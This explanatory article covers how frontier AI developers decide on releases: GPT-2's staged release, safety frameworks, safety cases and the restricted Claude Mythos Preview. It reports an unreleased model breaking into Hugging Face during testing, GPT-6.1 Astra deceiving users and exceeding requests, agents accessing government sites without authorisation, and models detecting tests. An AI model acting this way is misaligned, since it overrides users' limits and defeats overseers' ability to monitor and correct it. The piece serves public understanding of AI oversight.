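# How frontier AI release decisions shape long-run safety outcomes

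## What does releasing a frontier AI model involve?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Releasing a model means giving people outside the developer access to it, from a few partner companies to everyone with an internet connection. Developers mostly decide for themselves who may use each new model, when, and under what conditions, though governments have begun to take part. These decisions matter because the models' abilities are general, so a model that can repair a computer program can usually also help someone break into it.

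An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer can keep private, rent out or give away. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion of them. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Training a frontier model is expensive, but the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behavior. For that reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, single out the weights, ahead of training data and code, as particularly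 important for governance.

### The range of access

The scale now used to describe AI releases comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which arranges systems published from 2018 to 2022 along six levels. It is finer than the "open versus closed" distinction often used in public debate. Irene Solaiman had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, and by 2023 she was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

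| Level | What outsiders get | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without everything behind them | Meta's OPT-175B |
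| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

The staged level fits slightly oddly among the others because it describes a timetable, which a developer can apply to either hosted access or downloadable weights. Frontier developers now mostly choose among four options: internal deployment, limited release, public release with safeguards, and open weights.

A model normally starts in internal deployment, where the developer's own staff and systems use it, including for AI research. Outsiders have no access and may not know the model exists. The developer can record everything the model does and can stop using it at once. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after seeing failures during limited use that its existing tests had not captured. It restored limited access after building new tests and closer monitoring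 (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

In a limited release, selected outside organisations also get access to the model, as when Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with a group of security partners in 2026. How much the developer can see depends on how it delivers the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes two arrangements that OpenAI used with its research partners for GPT-2: a secure interface for generating text, and a copy of the model under a legal agreement. The developer can close an interface, but once a partner holds a copy, the developer has little more than the contract to rely on. Access can also spread beyond the approved users, as Solaiman warned, because they can share a login or a screen, or pass the weights to unapproved people.

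A public release opens the model to anyone through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets customers build the model into their own software. The weights stay on servers the developer controls. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can therefore update safety filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. Withdrawing the model stops future use but cannot retrieve what users have already obtained. That may include a good part of the model's ability, because users can train another model on its outputs to copy what it can do, a technique called distillation.

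With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. Zhang treats the release of weights as the critical boundary because none of the controls on a hosted model work afterwards. The developer cannot see who uses the downloaded copies, fix their filters or recall them. Özcan and colleagues describe this as having "no undo button". Weights can also become public by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the service began.

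People who are allowed to use a model may still be unable to use it in practice. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) therefore separates availability from accessibility. An open-weight model may be useless to people who lack the hardware or skill to run it, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach a mass audience, including bad actors. The four positions thus rank models more accurately by developer control than by number of users.

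Public release in particular relies on safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or check who holds an account. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards, such as a prompt that disguises what the user wants. Developers combine several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work, and attacks have become harder. But according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers in tests still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. If a model's weights are open, an attacker may not need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without external filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing. A public release with weak safeguards is therefore closer to open access than one with strong safeguards, although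 the developer can still strengthen them afterwards.

### The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

Much of this vocabulary dates from GPT-2, whose text was good enough in February 2019 to worry its developers. The model could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs, but it was poor at most of what people use language models for today.

OpenAI feared that others would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate people online, fill social media with abuse, and automate spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. The company called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss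 what such systems would mean.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The plan seems to have taken shape gradually, although Solaiman and colleagues, writing at the end, present it as a staged process from the start. In February OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the full trained model and would discuss its strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" arrived with the May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. The term's meaning has since changed. OpenAI published the weights of a larger model at each stage, so no step could be reversed. Staged release now usually means giving more users access in steps, often to a single hosted model, and the developer can restrict access again if something goes wrong.

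Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI worked with research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but little else. These people showed limited technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The team thought press coverage had prompted it.

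Researchers at Middlebury, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist positions. At Cornell, another partner, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

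The absence of visible misuse is weak evidence about what an immediate full release would have done. OpenAI could monitor public forums, but its researchers said that states and sophisticated criminal groups might be working out of view. For most of the nine months, people on those forums also had access to only the smaller models.

Meanwhile, other groups were catching up. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, rebuilt the model and decided against publishing it. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results.

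Many academics thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to its hinting at dangers without backing them up. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, came to accept part of the criticism. His *Import AI 375* (2024) says the team identified the right misuses but got the timing wrong. The misuses did occur, but mostly years later, with far better models, and they did less damage than he had expected. The team had imagined misusers as skilled as itself, whereas abuse at scale began only once there were interfaces that anyone could operate. Clark agreed that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its claims. He also assessed the value of controlling the model by estimating that if GPT-2 cost $100,000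 to train in 2019, a comparable model cost perhaps $500 five years later.

Clark also suspected that withholding the model had provoked others into building and publishing rivals, though this is hard to check. One of his examples is GROVER, a text generator from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Solaiman and colleagues had cited GROVER as a sign that caution was spreading, because its makers also released it in stages.

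OpenAI later judged its handling of GPT-2 more harshly than Clark did. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company attributed its "outsized caution" over the model to an old belief that transformative AI would arrive in one sudden jump. It now favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and since left OpenAI, rejected this account. Brundage wrote that nobody had based the decision on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing the model in increments while sharing lessons at each step already was iterative deployment. He worried that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger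 would justify holding a model back.

Clark and Brundage both helped write the 2019 report, so neither is impartial, but their views are compatible. The forecast was wrong about timing, and a cautious procedure can still be reasonable when nobody yet knows whether the forecast is wrong. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces how the industry largely stopped withholding models and instead began releasing them after testing them and adding safeguards. OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 and, after running it for two years, reported that actual misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

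### Four long-run outcomes

People worried that GPT-2 could be used for spam and fake news, which societies can recover from. Decisions about releasing frontier models now also affect outcomes that could last for decades or be impossible to reverse.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a very large scale, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on essential infrastructure. AI systems escape human control when they act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer correct or stop them. Power becomes concentrated when a small group gains lasting control because it alone has the most capable AI. The remaining outcome is how well society prepares, meaning whether institutions, defenders and the public adapt before a dangerous capability becomes common. Preparation matters largely because it affects the other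 three outcomes. It includes stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. The 2026 International AI Safety Report recommended all of these, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank.

Developers and their critics classify the dangers differently. OpenAI sorts the failures it worries about into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. It has no separate category for concentration of power, which appears mainly as a fear that authoritarian governments will pull ahead. Solaiman, who was concerned about large technology companies, put concentration of power first among the considerations in a release.

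A single release decision affects all four outcomes, often in opposite directions. If a developer keeps its best model internal, outsiders cannot misuse it unless they steal it. But only the developer can use its abilities, and defenders elsewhere cannot practise against it. If the model takes actions that nobody wanted, as can happen with long-running models, the public learns of them only if the company discloses them.

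Publishing the weights lets researchers anywhere examine the model and smaller companies build on it, and no single firm decides who may use it. It also gives people who want to do harm permanent access. How much that matters depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A limited release lets selected defenders prepare while keeping out most people who would misuse the model. But the developer chooses who gets access, which Solaiman considers a form of concentrated power in itself.

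GPT-2 was a small example of the same conflict. OpenAI wanted outsiders to build detectors for machine-written text, and in May 2019 it published samples from all four sizes of the model while withholding the two larger models themselves. Researchers could train a basic detector on the samples, but couldn't learn from them what a fine-tuned copy would write. Fine-tuning made detection harder. In one test, accuracy fell to 76 per cent after OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews. The group in Texas could study the problem because it was a partner. When OpenAI published the full model in November, every other researcher could study it too, but so could anyone who wanted to evade the detectors.

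## How do developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release?

Frontier developers mostly decide by following a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require before use or release. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had written one by 2025, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require large developers to publish one.

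### From threshold to sign-off

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without further safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, and weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage important work, such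 as the training of their own successors, and systems that could automate AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. In September 2026, the company rated a model Critical for the first time. That model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says it received the rating because, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

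The developer then tests whether a new model has the ability in question. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a badly prompted model may look harmless. In a public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. It thought these tests probably underestimated the models' abilities only slightly. The first version of the policy also required a buffer, so that a model would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because nobody could predict its proper size with confidence. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that the model was far enough from the threshold.

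If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer needs safeguards that match. At Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, these include classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, protects the model's weights against theft, and exempts some trusted users from the classifiers. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it considers the risks small enough, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. It planned to give the most advanced security functions to a group of testers first.

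Developers also bring in outside assessors. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (whether a model does what the people responsible for it intend). The assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises and can talk to employees. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

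When the model comes out, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports its test results. In a similar overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model resisted prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads) much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also less likely to delete data or make payments without permission. Anthropic supplements its system cards with a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the models' benefits justify their risks.

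Executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and the resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

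### How three frameworks compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025; rewrite announced in August 2026 | September 2025 |
| Thresholds | Weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI, automated research | High and Critical levels of dangerous capability | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| Internal deployment | Published risk analysis for the most concerning internal models | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Safety review of large-scale internal use at the AI-research levels |
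| Less careful rivals | No promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | May adjust its requirements, under conditions | Adoption of safeguards may depend on other developers |

All three frameworks cover internal deployment, but only for the most capable models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The company may already be using the model when the public learns about the risk. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, also covers internal deployment in some cases.

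Rules that apply only above a threshold give no protection when the developer wrongly judges a model to be below it. This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased model broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during testing. Nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. In this case, the model was therefore more dangerous inside the company than it would have been if released with those safeguards.

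OpenAI responded by requiring closer monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring increases the computing required by about 20 per cent. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

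The frameworks also differ in what they allow when rivals take less care. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. If all developers had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard everywhere. OpenAI's conditions reduce that danger, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

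Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

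Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it matches their safeguards. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to hurry is greatest. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report.

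Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and expects the text to have only some influence on what the company does.

### Safety cases

Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a model's risk is low. It used to list the exact controls that future models would need, but came to regard that approach as too rigid. Engineers in other industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case contains a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that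 connect the two, and an account of what remains uncertain.

A developer's grounds for claiming that a model is safe enough to release can change as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a developer can start by showing that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Once a model is capable of causing one, the developer has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

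Suppose a developer has a model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon, and wants to offer it through an API. The developer claims that the release will not make an attack with such a weapon significantly more likely. As evidence, it reports that hired experts tried 2,000 times to get usable instructions past the filters and never succeeded.

A low success rate could have produced the same result. After *n* independent attempts without a success, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 0.15 per cent. If the rate were that high, someone who could try 1,000 times would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore closes any account after 20 blocked requests, which lowers the chance to about 3 per cent per account.

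The argument now assumes that real attackers are no more skilled than the hired experts and that they have trouble opening new accounts, since 50 accounts would give them 1,000 attempts again. It covers only the hosted model, not downloaded copies of the weights, so it also assumes that nobody steals them. The main remaining uncertainty is whether someone will invent a jailbreak that the experts did not think of, because the 0.15 per cent figure would then no longer apply.

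OpenAI wants to apply this method during training, before a release is in question. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity.

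### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI published that proposal on 28 September 2026, the same day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

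The problem arose partly because the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful in an agent that works alone for hours, but a persistent model that meets an obstacle may look for a way round it, including one its user has forbidden. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

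OpenAI said it shelved the model because of how it behaved. High and Critical ratings measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had been willing to release GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level with added safeguards. Filters and account checks mainly stop users from misusing a model, so they offer less protection when the model itself deceives an honest user. Cancelling the public release removes only part of that danger if staff keep using the model internally. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe in both public and internal use.

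OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so the public waited about a month longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Also in November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It described separate protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and further measures against misuse and misalignment after release.

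### Anthropic's biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers new weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, so it was deciding whether Mythos 5.2 needed more than the existing safeguards. Above the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider range of uses and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even a well-funded group should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

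In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in abilities. If abilities grow smoothly, a developer can watch successive models approach the threshold and prepare stronger safeguards in time. If one model is suddenly much better than the last, the developer may not learn of the danger until the model is finished and customers are waiting for it, so a correct judgement about Mythos 5.2 is little evidence about the safety of the next model.

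Anthropic's record supports the doubt. In 2024, it found that it could not measure its safety buffer, but it considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew. It added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. By February 2026, it was increasingly hard for Anthropic to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and the assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Writing such a report early is a sensible response to uncertainty about a threshold, though it does not help the developer foresee a jump in abilities.

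### The limits of pre-release testing

Tests of behavior are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave well during the test and differently with real users. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep the risk of sabotage low, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model passes an alignment test that its predecessor failed, the developer may have corrected the behavior, or the new model may just be better at noticing the test.

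*How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI looks beyond fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, simulating their deployment, and having auditors try to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring ordinary work is probably the most useful of these methods, because ordinary work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But it also means running the model on real tasks before developers know whether it is safe. Monitors can read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Because of its results with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stresses that auditors also need methods that do not depend on this text.

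Another weakness is that the firm that profits from a release also sets the thresholds. Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026, six months before it judged that Mythos 5.2 was below that threshold. It changed its definition of automated AI research in April and again in July. Anthropic says it made these changes to describe the dangers more accurately, and it publishes each one, so outsiders can compare the versions. But they cannot easily tell whether a company would have made the same change if its next model had been safely below the old threshold.

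Anthropic largely accepts the objection. It says in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Until then, it has its own checks, including a channel for employees to report violations and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether its decisions were right. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is better evidence that internal standards can work, since OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. But a single case cannot show how often commercial pressure overrides those standards when no outsider is checking.

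Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. They could not tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, or what the standard was. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous. One response is OpenAI's use of embedded assessors, who can examine systems the company will not publish. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and discloses where it has removed material from the public version.

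Anthropic must also obtain an outside review, but only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who see almost everything and may publish their criticism. The reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report but does not yet require it, so a model could already be in use when the reviewers publish their objections.

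## What did restricting Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a developer withholding a finished model from the public. Anthropic began using it internally in February 2026 and soon gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. It announced the model on 7 April, and nine weeks later it released a public model of the same class with new safeguards. The restriction kept an unusually capable hacking tool away from most people during that time, and large software companies used the model to find and fix many flaws. It is much harder to establish whether this prevented any attacks.

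### From internal use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, after the company had spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, according to the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic had never done such a review before using a model internally.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, the programme that gave outsiders access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) raised the concern that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of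 code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which normally governs the company's releases, did not require the restriction because it has no threshold for hacking.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. They were Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network supplier Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Many had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days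 on what it had learned, and did so after 45.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. It said it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and knew of no other developer that had.

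One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, declaring its safeguards robust enough for release. Fable 5 is a newer model than Mythos Preview, which never became public. Classifiers screen for requests that involve hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Project Glasswing's partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the safeguards against hacking. A US export directive soon interrupted access to both versions, but Anthropic later restored it.

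Outsiders cannot tell what changed in the week between Anthropic's two statements about safeguards. The company may have been waiting for final test results, or it may have lowered its estimate of what a release required. Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty, who earn rewards for breaking a system, found no universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of dangerous requests) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to be cautious, so they blocked some harmless work. The delay therefore gave the company time to build safeguards it thought it lacked in April, though the UK result suggests that skilled attackers might eventually get through.

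### The defender head start

A defender head start is the period in which defenders can use a capability that attackers do not yet have. After defenders find a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and tell the program's maintainers, who then write a patch that users must install. If attackers gain a similar capability before everyone has installed the patch, they can find the same flaw and use it against those who have not updated.

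The software industry conventionally waits 90 days before publishing the details of a newly discovered flaw. Fable 5 came out only nine weeks after the announcement, though many partners had started several weeks before it. A maintainer who heard from Anthropic on 7 April could still have been working within the normal period when Fable 5 came out. The partners' head start continued after the release, because Fable 5 redirects hacking requests to a weaker model while Glasswing's partners have the full version. It ends when attackers defeat the safeguards, steal the model or obtain a comparable one elsewhere.

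The value of the head start also depends on how much better the restricted model is than those attackers can already use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on this in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It considered the ability to discover flaws separately from the ability to develop exploits, which means turning known flaws into working ways to misuse a program.

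Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to measure exploit development. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some early comparisons rated the two models as equal, but those tests used either an earlier version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

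Epoch AI could not establish how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering flaws than earlier models. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the model became available at the same time as funding to use it, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already tried several AI scanners.

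Mozilla's results with its Firefox browser suggest a larger gain. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions are nearly the same program, but Anthropic, which reported the comparison, did not mention how much time and money Mozilla spent on each search.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, likewise found a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine from its simulated attacks whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

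Mythos Preview's lead in exploit development is a good reason to keep it away from attackers, who need working exploits. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, and with enough funding they might have done much of that with public models. Anthropic reports that customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Project Glasswing combined restricted access to Mythos Preview with a large subsidy for defence, which Anthropic could have offered without the restricted model. Mythos Preview probably still had an advantage, because Epoch AI concluded that it raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better, which saves time for the people checking its findings.

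### Flaws found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Such companies own their code and employ people who can fix it, so they were well placed to use a head start. But outsiders cannot count most of their repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public figures leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

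The public figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. On 2 November, they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
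| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Critics use a lower number. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On this count, the fixed share is about 4 per cent.

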